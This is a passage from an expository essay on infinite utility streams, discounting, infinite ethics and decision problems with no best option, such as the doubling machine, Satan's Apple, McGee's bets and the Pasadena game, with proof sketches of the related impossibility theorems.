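Reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, usually uses geometric discounting. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to other discount functions and reports that a time-consistent method reached high returns faster than an earlier method that was not time-consistent.

Geometric discounting has another defence that Ramsey's objection does not apply to. If an agent has a probability of 1 − γ of ceasing to exist at each step, and cares about nothing after that, then γ is its chance of surviving each step. But this interpretation makes the value of γ a question of fact. An agent that came to think it would probably last much longer would have to raise γ, and if it gave a sizeable probability to lasting for ever, no γ below 1 would describe its beliefs.

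### Why no number can represent equal treatment

Discounting gives each bounded stream a number but favours early times. The long-run average treats all times alike, but some improvements leave it unchanged. Economists asked whether any criterion could avoid both problems. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that a complete ranking that respects every improvement and treats all times alike cannot be continuous. Two streams count as close here if their utilities are close at every step.

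Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra removed the continuity condition in 2003. They proved that no function can assign a real number to every endless stream so that the number rises whenever some steps improve and none gets worse, and stays the same whenever two steps swap utilities. The theorem holds even if the only possible utilities are 0 and 1. The proof assumes that such a function, *W*, exists and derives a contradiction.

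1. Label the time steps with the fractions between 0 and 1, using each fraction once: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on.

2. For any real number *p* between 0 and 1, let *x*(*p*) be the stream that has a 1 at every step whose label is below *p* and a 0 at every other step. For example, *x*(0.5) begins 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

3. Let *y*(*p*) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1, so that *y*(0.5) begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. This is an improvement, so *W* gives *y*(*p*) a higher number than *x*(*p*). Between the two numbers there is a gap.

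4. Now take a larger number *q*. The stream *x*(*q*) has a 1 wherever *x*(*p*) has one, and at infinitely many further steps, because infinitely many fractions lie between *p* and *q*. The stream *y*(*p*) has only one extra 1. If this 1 falls on a step where *x*(*q*) has a 0, exchange it with the 0 at one of the further steps, which leaves its number under *W* unchanged. Either way, *x*(*q*) is now an improvement on the result, so *W* gives *x*(*q*) a higher number than *y*(*p*).

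5. The gap for *p* therefore lies wholly below the gap for *q*. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But there are more real numbers than fractions, which is a contradiction.

The theorem leaves open whether an agent can rank streams without assigning them numbers. Under the overtaking ranking, a stream ranks higher if its utility rises at a single step, and its rank stays the same if two steps exchange their utilities. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) extend the theorem to this ranking in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, showing that no real-valued function preserves it.

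### Rankings that nobody can write down

Overtaking leaves many pairs of streams unranked, but Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that the gaps can be filled to give a complete ranking. He started with a partial ranking in which one stream is better than another if reordering finitely many of its entries makes it an improvement on the other. He then applied a general theorem that any partial ranking of this sort can be extended to a complete one.

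That theorem depends on the Axiom of Choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. Zame proves that this dependence is unavoidable. He considers complete rankings of streams with utilities between 0 and 1. These rankings must put a stream higher if it is better at every step, and must not change when finitely many steps exchange utilities. For any such ranking, the set of pairs it puts in a given order is too irregular to have a measurable size. It follows that one can neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists from the weaker axioms that suffice for almost all formal economics and classical analysis. Even with the full Axiom of Choice, no ranking defined by a formula can be proved to meet the conditions.

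Zame had also claimed that any such ranking must treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, refutes this with a ranking that puts almost every pair in a strict order. The error concerned sets without a measurable size. Two such sets can each contain no measurable part of positive size even though their union contains one. Zame's other theorems don't rely on this step and remain correct. The correction also lists later results by Luc Lauwers, Ram Sewak Dubey and Giorgio Laguzzi, who show in different ways that such rankings imply the existence of other irregular sets.

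A finite machine needs a ranking that it can compute, so it has to accept some drawback. Discounting favours early times, averaging overlooks some losses, and an incomplete ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked. The last of these seems the least serious, as long as the machine can still compare the plans it is choosing between.

### Infinite totals spread over space

A universe without spatial limits may contain infinitely many people at a single moment, so the total value could be infinite even without an endless future. Bostrom (2011) argues in *Infinite Ethics* that this possibility threatens every moral theory that judges acts by how much good and bad the world contains overall. He calls a world canonically infinite if it contains infinitely many things that are good by at least some fixed amount and infinitely many that are bad by at least that amount. Current cosmology tentatively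 suggests that our world is canonically infinite.

A person can do only a finite amount of good or bad, and adding a finite amount to an infinite one does not change it. So in a world with infinite good and infinite bad, no act would change either total. In Bostrom's example, a theory that judges acts by these totals implies that it doesn't matter whether we cause another holocaust or prevent one. This follows even if we aren't sure that the world is infinite, because any positive probability of a canonically infinite world makes the expected amounts of good and bad infinite for every act.

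Someone who faces infinite stakes in a private decision can reply that they do not care infinitely about anything. Bostrom points out that this reply does not work for a moral theory that adds up value, because infinitely many lives of at least some fixed positive value have an infinite total whatever anyone prefers. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) note in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that discounting over time does not solve the problem, because it leaves infinitely many people at the same distance in time. We would have to discount over space as well, and a person's moral importance would then depend on how far away they live.

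### Comparing worlds over expanding regions

The more promising reply compares two worlds place by place, as overtaking compares two streams step by step. Bostrom discusses a principle of this kind from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, for two worlds that contain the same places. The first world is better overall if we can enlarge any finite set of places so that the first world is better there, and stays better however we enlarge the set further. For example, suppose the first world has values 2, 2, 2, 2, … and the second has 1, 3, 1, 1, …. The second is better at one place, but the first has the higher total over any three places or more.

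This principle works without any order among the places, but it gives no ranking if each world is better at infinitely many of them. Suppose one world has the values 3, 2, 3, 2, … and another has 4, 0, 4, 0, …. The second world is better by 1 at the first place, the first is better by 2 at the next, and so on in turn. If we may pick places freely, we can always add enough places where the second world is better to put it ahead. Vallentyne and Kagan therefore give a stronger principle for places with a natural order, such as times or points in space, which compares worlds only over connected, bounded regions. The first world has the higher total over any stretch of at least four places, even if the series extends endlessly in both directions.

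These comparisons depend on which regions we use. On an endless street, one policy might give one unit of benefit to everyone west of the town hall, and another might give the same to everyone east of it. The policies always tie over stretches centred on the town hall. But the first is eventually ahead by ten units if the stretches are centred five houses to the west, and the second is ahead by ten if they are centred five houses to the east. Vallentyne and Kagan avoid an arbitrary centre by ranking one policy above another only if it does better in all sufficiently large regions, but this leaves the two policies unranked.

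A related problem is that the ranking can depend on where people live. Bostrom describes a hotel with infinitely many rooms, in which the guests' welfare by room number is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …. The principle for ordered places ranks this pattern above 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … because two thirds of the rooms hold happy guests instead of one third. Yet both patterns contain infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many unhappy ones, so the guests could turn the first into the second by exchanging rooms. By this principle, the exchange would make the hotel worse, although no guest would be worse off. Bostrom considers this a departure from classical utilitarianism, though perhaps one that some theories could accept.

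We cannot avoid the problem by treating worlds as equally good whenever they differ only in who has which utility. Suppose there is one person for each integer, and each person's utility equals their integer. If everyone's utility rises by 1, everyone is better off, but the new world contains exactly the same utilities as the old one, each belonging to a different person. A theory that ignores who has which utility therefore cannot count every change that benefits everyone as an improvement. Tarsney and Wilkinson list this conflict among several impossibility results.

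Another of these results concerns what counts as a place, as illustrated by a case in the style of the philosopher James Cain. In one world, infinitely many immortal people start out happy, and each day one more of them begins to suffer for ever. In another, they all start out suffering, and each day one more becomes happy for ever. On any given day, the first world has infinitely many happy people and only finitely many who suffer, while the second has the reverse. But every person in the first world is happy for finitely many days and then suffers for ever, while every person in the second suffers for finitely many days and is then happy for ever. The first world is therefore better if the two are compared day by day, but worse if they are compared person by person.

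Bostrom also considers the average value per unit of spacetime, the spatial counterpart of the long-run average. Unlike the regional principles, it gives worlds numbers we can multiply by probabilities. But it applies only to worlds that are roughly uniform on a large scale, and on its own it does not distinguish a large world from a small one with the same average. Finite changes also leave the average of an infinite world unchanged, so this approach doesn't remove the paralysis. Bostrom also tries giving infinite worlds hyperreal values, which include infinite numbers of different sizes.

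### From ranking worlds to choosing acts

Meacham points out in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that even a complete ranking of worlds would not be enough for making choices under uncertainty. Those choices depend on how much better one outcome is than another, as the umbrella example showed, and a ranking gives only the order.

Meacham therefore compares acts directly, by subtracting each contribution to utility under one act from the matching contribution under the other and adding up the differences. In his example there are infinitely many babies, each with some candy and a utility of 2. Stealing from the first baby lowers its utility to 1. Total utility is undefined under both acts, but the difference between leaving the babies alone and stealing is 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1, so stealing is wrong. If the thief robs all the babies, the difference is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without bound. Meacham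 counts such a sum as positive infinity, so this theft is wrong too. The method requires a natural way of pairing each contribution under one act with a contribution under the other.

Tarsney and Wilkinson reach a similar principle and extend it to uncertain outcomes. For each place and each amount of value, they take the probability that the place has that value under the first act, subtract the probability that it does under the second, and multiply the difference by the value. If the sum of these terms is positive, the first act is better. The sum must be the same whatever order the terms are added in, so we don't have to choose a sequence of regions.

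Suppose, for example, that infinitely many places each have a value of 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whichever act we choose. The acts affect only three other places. The first act gives them values of 2, 2 and 0 on heads and 2, 0 and 0 on tails. The second gives them 2, 0 and 2 on heads and 0 at all three on tails. The unaffected places cancel when we compare the acts. The expected total at the other three is 3 for the first act and 2 for the second, so the first act is better.

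This answers the paralysis argument for acts that alter the prospects of only finitely many places. Tarsney and Wilkinson think most acts may be like this, because no signal travels faster than light and life as we know it will probably end when the universe runs down. Random fluctuations might go on producing conscious beings forever even then, and our acts might affect which ones appear. But we have no evidence about the direction of these effects, so they do not change the probabilities on which we act.

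Some speculative hypotheses allow predictable effects on infinitely many places, for example if our descendants could create new universes. Suppose an act raises the probability that an infinite, happy population will exist from 50% to 51%. The sum of the differences is then infinite, so the act is better than any alternative with only finite advantages. In another case, an infinite population is certain to exist, and the act raises the probability that its members' values are 2, 6, 2, 6, … instead of 3, 4, 3, 4, …. The differences alternate between −1 and +2, so without an order among the places their sum has no definite value. Tarsney and Wilkinson find it plausible that the two options are not comparable. They think many people would see it as a reason to abandon the theory that adds up value if many real choices turned out to be like this. An agent whose choice is also evidence about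 what infinitely many copies of it do would face such cases more often.

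## Choices that have no best option

An agent that can compare all its options may still find that none of them is best. The philosopher John Pollock gave an example in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, and its owner must decide when to drink it. According to the blog essay *holistic rationality* (2006), an immortal owner who thinks only about the present day will always do better to wait one more day. She therefore never drinks the wine, which is the worst possible result.

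The doubling machine with a single production run has the same problem. Stopping at step *t* yields 2ᵗ units, and never stopping yields nothing.

### Discounting and ceilings

Discounting solves the machine's problem only if it is steep enough. With a discount factor γ, stopping at step *t* has a value of (2γ)ᵗ. If γ is 0.4, the values are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, so the machine should stop at step 0. The same holds for any γ below 1/2. If γ is exactly 1/2, every stopping time has a value of 1, so all are equally good. Above 1/2, the values grow without limit, so there is again no best time.

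The result is especially strange if γ is the machine's chance of surviving each step. If γ is 51%, planning to produce at step 100 has an expected yield of 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2 units, compared with one unit for producing immediately. The machine has less than one chance in 10²⁹ of surviving that long, yet planning to produce at step 101 has an even higher expected yield.

*The Doubling Box*, an online essay about a sealed box whose contents double every day until its owner opens it, extends the point to other kinds of discounting. As long as the discount weights never fall to zero, the contents could grow fast enough to more than offset the discounting.

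A ceiling on utility does not remove the problem either. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example with two actions, one of which we can think of as pressing a button. Only the first press counts, and at step *t* it yields a utility of 1 − 1/*t*, which is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. The agent should press at some point, but because it doesn't discount, pressing one step later is always better.

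The discussion below Stuart Armstrong's essay *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* includes a less artificial case. A machine gets a utility of 1 if it makes one paperclip and then switches itself off, and 0 otherwise. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may always prefer to check once more before switching off. One participant objected that nobody would give a machine such a goal, since endless checking would do no harm if the goal didn't require switching off. Another replied that a designer might add that requirement as a safety measure, to keep the machine from doing anything else.

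Lattimore and Hutter's waiting agent faced the same series of rewards as the button offers, and geometric discounting with γ = 0.9 gave it a best time to collect. Combining a ceiling on rewards with discounting can therefore produce a best option when neither does so alone.

### When a best policy must exist

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an agent has an optimal policy if two conditions hold. First, the agent must have finitely many possible actions and percepts (inputs from the world) at each step. Second, its utility function must be continuous at infinity, which means that for any amount of utility, however small, there is a step after which nothing that happens can change the total by more than that amount. Rewards between 0 and 1 with a discount factor of 0.9 meet the second condition. After 100 steps, for example, all later rewards together add less than 0.0003.

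The button violates continuity because an agent can still end up with almost 1 or with 0, no matter how many steps it has waited.

Wyeth and Hutter's proof uses compactness, a mathematical property of the set of possible histories, and it also covers histories that end after finitely many steps. In plain terms, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Let *V* be the lowest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds. Take an endless series of policies whose expected utilities approach *V*.

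2. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many policies in the series begin with the same one. Keep only those. There are also finitely many percepts, and so finitely many ways of responding to them at the second step. Infinitely many of the remaining policies must therefore agree there too. Continue like this through all later steps.

3. The choices on which the policies agree make up a new policy. For any number *n*, the series contains policies that match it for the first *n* steps and have expected utilities as close to *V* as we like.

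4. By continuity, what happens after step *n* hardly matters if *n* is large enough. The new policy's expected utility is therefore also as close to *V* as we like, which means that it equals *V*.

The button example shows how the proof fails without continuity. Pressing at step 2, step 3, step 4 and so on gives values that approach 1, but these policies converge to waiting at every step, which is worth 0.

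The other condition matters even when there is no future to consider. In one of Armstrong's puzzles, a powerful being asks the agent for any real number *r* above zero and grants a utility of 1 − *r*. Whatever number the agent names, half that number would have been better. Nothing happens afterwards, so continuity holds trivially, but the single step offers infinitely many options.

Together, the two conditions also imply that utility has an upper limit. By continuity, there is some step after which nothing can change utility by more than 1, and only finitely many histories lead up to that step. The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent whose goal is to make as many units as possible.

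One reader of *The Doubling Box* proposed a utility function that meets the continuity condition. Events today can add at most 1,000 units of utility, events tomorrow at most 500, events the day after at most 250, and so on. A box that starts with one unit and doubles daily then gives 16 units after four days. After five days the limit reduces its 32 units to 31.25, and after six days the limit is below 16, so the owner should open it after five days. In response, the essay's author added a box that grows at ever shorter intervals and disappears at a fixed time. Its owner has infinitely many chances to open it before then, so a limit that falls with the date no longer makes the later chances unimportant.

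Continuity guarantees a best policy, but some problems without continuity also have one. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case in which Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Always saying "1" is a best policy, even though no finite number of his answers can determine whether he wins.

### Choosing something close to the best

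When utility has a ceiling, an agent with no best option can still choose one that no other option beats by much. If it presses the button at step 1,000, it gets 0.999, and no other policy could add more than 0.001. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's essay suggests setting a tiny amount of utility and never giving up more than that.

The same approach works for a series of trades mentioned in *The Doubling Box*. A player has $1, which she can trade for a 1/2 chance of $2.01. She can trade that for a 1/4 chance of $4.03, then for a 1/8 chance of $8.07, and so on. Each trade increases the expected value, from $1 to $1.005, then to $1.0075, then to $1.00875, but if she keeps trading forever she ends up with nothing. The expected value never reaches $1.01, so she gives up less than a cent of expected value if she refuses every trade.

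The doubling machine has no such option. If it stops at step 1,000, it gets half of what one more step would have given it and less than a thousandth of what ten more would have. These fractions are the same at every step, so waiting longer brings it no closer to the best it could do.

The button and the machine have the same ranking of options, in which acting later is always better and never acting is worst. They differ in which gambles the agent should accept. An agent that can have 0.999 for certain should refuse any gamble with more than one chance in 1,000 of ending with nothing, since even a perfect result is worth only 1. At step 1,000, the machine should accept a 99.9% risk of making nothing for a 0.1% chance of ten more doublings, because 0.001 × 1,024 is slightly more than 1.

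Some readers of *The Doubling Box* suggest choosing the stopping time at random. If the machine tosses a fair coin at each step and starts production the first time the coin lands heads, it faces the St Petersburg gamble. Its expected yield is infinite, although it is practically certain to stop. But half the time it would stop at the first step with two units. A 1% chance of stopping at each step also gives an infinite expected yield and seems much better, and a 0.1% chance seems better still. With a zero chance, the machine never starts production and yields nothing, so there is no best probability either.

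casebash (2016), in *The Number Choosing Game*, concludes from such problems that perfect rationality does not exist even in theory. This follows if perfect rationality means always choosing an option with the highest utility. We could also conclude that this is a poor definition, since it makes an agent's rationality depend on which options it happens to have.

Pollock's later work takes the second route. Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, describes decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target, instead of a search for the optimal plan. Pollock argues that the agent should find good plans and improve them as better ones come along, because there may be no plan with maximal expected utility, and even if there is one, real agents could not feasibly compute it.

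His advice suits problems where better plans take effort to find. It helps less with his own wine example, where a better plan is always obvious. An owner who adopted each improvement would keep postponing the date and never drink the wine.

### Infinitely many choices, each of them good

An agent can also go wrong by making infinitely many choices that each look good. In Satan's Apple, a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take any number of pieces, but she has to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much of the apple as possible.

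Satan tells her to think about one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she can add this piece without penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave the Garden anyway and might as well have this piece. Taking it is therefore better whatever she does about the rest. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

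Suppose Eve decides about all the pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Satan's premise is true but his conclusion doesn't follow. His argument, like the one for the green trousers, works only if there is a best choice, and Eve has none because she can improve any finite selection by adding one more piece. They suggest that she take some very large finite number of pieces. Since the apple is finite in size, she can leave as little of it behind as she likes by taking enough of them.

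Vann McGee's 1999 argument against unbounded utility uses bets with the same structure. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The table shows the first four bets, with gains and losses in units of utility. A bet is void where its row is blank.

| Bet | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Never tails | Expected value |
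|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | | | | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −4 | +9 | | | | 0.25 |
| 3 | | −10 | +21 | | | 0.125 |
| 4 | | | −22 | +45 | | 0.0625 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The fifth bet loses 46 if the first tails comes on toss 4, and the series continues in the same way. Each bet has a positive expected value, so an agent that considers them one at a time accepts them all and loses 1 whatever the coin does. The gains and losses grow without limit, so nobody could offer the whole series to an agent with bounded utility.

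The first *n* bets together are worth 2 − 1/2ⁿ, so their value rises towards a limit, as it does with the button. It drops to −1 only if the agent accepts every bet. Stopping after ten bets gives an expected value of 1.999, but the agent gains in only one case in 1,024, when it wins 3,069. It breaks even in one other case and loses 1 in the remaining 1,022.

To conclude from the sure loss that the agent is irrational, McGee must also assume that an agent that considers each bet favourable is committed to considering the whole package favourable. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this principle for infinite packages. Satan's Apple shows that it fails even without bets or chance, since each piece is worth taking but the whole apple is not. They also give an example of coherent preferences that require unbounded utility. Methuselah prefers any chance of extra years, however small, to a sure dollar,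 as long as the number of years is large enough.

They think the trouble comes from infinite sums, and they give an example that involves no chance. Friends numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on stand in a line, and each friend *n* from 1 onwards gives *n* dollars to the friend before. Everyone ends up a dollar richer, although no money comes from outside the line. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* makes a similar point about the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which appears to equal plus or minus infinity depending on how we group the terms. We conclude from this that the series has no sum, not that there is a largest whole number.

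According to *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, McGee conceded that mortals never face infinitely many bets, but he thought it would be surprising if rationality worked only for agents that make finitely many choices. Arntzenius and colleagues can agree, since on their account an agent that chooses a complete set of bets at once can accept a finite number and do well.

### The power to bind oneself

An agent that has to make its choices one after another faces a further difficulty. Suppose Eve decides about each piece in turn, faster and faster, until she has decided about all of them within an hour. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that what she should do depends on how much control she has over her later choices.

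If she can bind herself irrevocably, she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after a million pieces she will have good reason to take one more. If she can't bind herself, she has to predict how each choice will affect the later ones. For instance, if she is confident that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. But if she is always certain that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she should take each piece, and she loses the Garden.

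Arntzenius and colleagues accept this result. To make it more plausible, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding for Eve about a single piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so should advise Eve to take piece 37. The same is true of every adviser, so Eve takes every piece and has to leave, although no adviser made a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational.

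*Holistic rationality* defends the opposite view, that a rational person resolves in advance to drink the wine on some particular day and does so even though waiting would then be better. She can foresee that deciding day by day leads to the worst result, so deciding that way cannot be rational when better results are available. Arntzenius and colleagues reply, in effect, that if every single choice is rational, there is nothing left to blame the agent for. A rule about the whole sequence would also not bind someone who faces only one decision at a time.

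Part of this disagreement is about what the agent is able to do. If a resolution the wine's owner makes today controls what she does on day 1,000, she can bind herself, and both sides agree that she should. If it doesn't, the better result was never available to her. Fred's case depends on the same question. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he might say "0" every time. Arntzenius and colleagues consider this irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him likely to say "1" infinitely often.

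With unbounded utility, two choices are enough to cause this kind of loss. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine two lottery tickets, *A* and *B*, each worth a power of two in dollars, with every dollar adding the same utility. One ticket is always worth twice as much as the other. If *A* is worth $4, for example, *B* is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, or about $4.57 on average. Whatever *A* is worth, *B* is worth more on average, and the reverse also holds. This is possible only because both tickets have infinite expected value. If the expected values were finite, each would have to be greater than the other, which is impossible.

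The player learns the value of *A*. She may then pay one cent for an exchange in which she receives the difference if *B* is worth more and pays the difference if *B* is worth less. She then forgets what *A* was worth, learns the value of *B*, and may pay another cent for the reverse exchange. Each exchange looks profitable when she makes it, but together they cancel out and cost her two cents. If she could commit beforehand, she would refuse both.

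The commitment has to be extremely reliable. If Eve resolves to refuse every piece but has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each one by mistake, she is practically certain to take infinitely many of the infinitely many pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this observation to the philosopher Jamie Dreier. To avoid taking infinitely many, her chance of a mistake would have to shrink from piece to piece, fast enough for the chances to have a finite sum. Mistakes can help the doubling machine, however. If it keeps building but has a small fixed chance at each step of starting production by accident, it will almost certainly make something eventually.

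An agent that can fix its whole policy at the start can therefore avoid the worst results. The machine can commit to producing at step 1,000, and Eve can commit to a million pieces. But the machine still has to choose the number, and there is no best one. If it can commit at any time, it may also put off doing so, because tomorrow it can commit to a later step than it would have picked today. If it always waits, it never stops building.

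### What a finite agent can choose

Armstrong blames these problems on having infinitely many options, not on unbounded utility, and argues that no physical agent has infinitely many. Suppose the man in Purgatory has an hour to think before he answers God. He might decide to count the days and refuse the offer once he loses count. He might refuse with some fixed probability each day. Or he might refuse at once, because he knows that otherwise he could never stop. He can consider only finitely many such policies in an hour. He can estimate the expected utility of each, so at least one has the highest estimate.

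The argument does not assume the man has perfect willpower, because the estimates include how likely he is to keep to each policy. It also works whether his behaviour follows fixed laws or is partly random. His decision in that hour, together with the laws of nature, determines how many days he will accept, or at least the probability of each number.

The number of days therefore depends on computing resources. If a machine's only memory is a counter with 300 switches, and it receives no new input from its surroundings, it must start repeating itself within 2³⁰⁰ steps, so if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will.

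An agent with unlimited paper can hold out much longer. The Busy Beaver number for a given number of internal states is the most steps that a program with that many states can run on a blank tape before it halts. With two symbols, the number is 107 for four states and 47,176,870 for five. No program can compute these numbers for every size. Armstrong concludes that each agent has a best policy among those it could carry out, but is unlikely to find it, and that some agents will do better than others. He advises estimating the largest number one can compute and store, and holding out for that many days. *The Doubling Box* proposes a similar answer for when to open the box.

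One objection in the discussion is that this avoids the real problem. For any agent that stops at some number, another could stop later and do better, so no answer is a solution, just as no whole number is the largest. This is correct as a claim about all possible agents. But a particular machine has to choose among its own policies, which don't include the better policy of a larger machine.

Another objection is that the agent could use chance to produce its number. It writes a 1 and then tosses a coin, adding a zero each time it lands heads and stopping at the first tails. With unlimited paper, the expected size of the resulting number is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 10 + 1/8 × 100 + …, which is infinite. The Busy Beaver limit does not apply, because the procedure could in principle run for ever. Armstrong accepted that this probably works but replied that the agent still has to choose among such procedures.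 Adding 1 to the number a procedure produces gives a better procedure. His critic then asked how to compare options that all have infinite expected value. Armstrong suggested using the average difference between them, and conceded that this would not rank every pair.

The hour of thinking also matters more than Armstrong allows. He says its length is a matter of convenience, but notes that an agent that reconsiders every second will nearly always do best to think for one more second. That agent faces the original problem again, with thinking in place of waiting. A limit on thinking time avoids this, but the limit has to come from something other than comparing options.

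His argument is weakest for an agent that can grow. At any moment the doubling machine has finitely many states and can carry out only finitely many policies. But it can use its capacity to build more memory, which lets it carry out new policies, including some that stop later. The resources that were supposed to limit its choice then depend on when it decides to stop building.

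## Theorems against unbounded utility

The doubling machine struggles because it has infinitely many options. An agent with unbounded utility can be unable to choose between just two options if one is a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes. The St Petersburg gamble has an infinite expected value, but some gambles have no expected value at all. Several theorems also show that unbounded utility contradicts principles that seem obviously true of finite gambles.

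### The Pasadena game

*Vexing Expectations* (Nover and Hájek 2004) introduces the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the player receives 2ⁿ/*n* dollars when *n* is odd and pays 2ⁿ/*n* dollars when *n* is even. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
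| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 |

In this order, the last column adds up to 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, or about 0.69, so the game seems to be worth 69 cents. But the same terms have different sums in other orders. If we take two gains before each loss, the sum is (1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + …, or about 1.04. If we take two losses after each gain, it is (1 − 1/2 − 1/4) + (1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8) + …, or about 0.35.

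We can reach any total by reordering the terms. To get 2, we add the first eight gains, which bring the total just above 2, then subtract the first loss, which brings it down to 1.52. The next thirteen gains lift it just above 2 again, we subtract the second loss, and so on. The gains alone add up to infinity, so we can always get back above 2, and the total converges to 2 because the terms shrink toward zero. As *A Puzzle About Sums* explains, Bernhard Riemann proved that this works for every series that converges but would diverge if its negative terms were made positive. Reordering the payoff table changes the total but not the game, so the game has no expected value.

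One might reply that we should add the terms in the order of the tosses, since that order is natural. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) argues that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that the real paradox is a different game, in which the player loses 2, wins 4, loses 8, wins 16 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the terms −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 even in the order of the tosses. Nover and Hájek reject the idea of a privileged order. We could also offer the Pasadena game without any tosses, by letting the player draw one sealed envelope that contains the number *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ.

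According to *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008), Terrence Fine showed that the usual axioms are consistent with any finite value for the Pasadena game. The axioms even allow an agent to prefer this game to the Altadena game, in which every payoff is a dollar higher.

Peterson (2013), in *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle*, shows that the problem can arise even when no chance is involved. Suppose an act is certain to have effects worth 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on in infinitely many places. Unless the places have an order, the act's total value can again be anything, depending on the order in which the effects are added.

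### A gamble that is better than itself

A missing value is less serious than a contradiction. The following three principles about preferences between gambles lead to one:

- The agent never prefers one gamble to another and also the other to the first.
- There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent would give up any outcome in the series for an even chance of the next one, with nothing otherwise. It also prefers an even chance of the lowest prize to nothing.
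- Suppose we divide two gambles into matching parts with the same probabilities. If every part of one gamble is better than the matching part of the other, that gamble is better as a whole. This holds even if there are infinitely many parts.

If an agent's utility is the number of units it has, the outcomes could be 1, 3, 9, 27 units and so on. The proof then takes four steps.

1. Take a gamble that gives nothing with probability 1/2, one unit with probability 1/4, three units with probability 1/8, nine units with probability 1/16, and so on.

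2. Replace each outcome in this gamble with an even chance of the next outcome or nothing. Each replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble must be better than the old one.

3. Work out the probabilities in the new gamble:

| Outcome replaced | Its probability | Probability that moves to nothing | Probability that moves to the next outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 (one unit) |
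| One unit | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 (three units) |
| Three units | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 (nine units) |
| Nine units | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 (27 units) |

4. The new gamble gives nothing with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, one unit with probability 1/4, three units with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the old gamble, so the agent prefers the gamble to itself.

The proof does not require a utility function or assume that the agent can compare every pair of gambles. An agent could avoid the contradiction by treating all gambles with infinite expected value as equally good, but it would then value a one-in-a-million chance of a St Petersburg ticket as much as the ticket itself.

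A stronger theorem uses a weaker version of the third principle: if every part of a gamble is better than some fixed outcome, the whole gamble is better than that outcome, and if every part is worse, the whole gamble is worse. But the theorem also assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good.

Suppose a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She gains 1 if the first heads comes on toss 1, loses 3 if it comes on toss 2, gains 9 on toss 3, loses 27 on toss 4, and so on. If the first heads comes on toss 1 or 2, she loses 1/3 on average. If it comes on toss 3 or 4, she loses 3 on average, and on toss 5 or 6 she loses 27. Every part of the gamble is worse than nothing, so the whole gamble is too. But we can also group the outcomes differently, with toss 1 on its own. She then gains 1 on toss 1, an average of 1 on toss 2 or 3, an average of 9 on toss 4 or 5,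 and so on, so the gamble is better than nothing. Denying that infinitely good gambles can be compared with each other doesn't remove this contradiction, because the proof compares the gamble only with getting nothing.

### No outcome as good as the ticket

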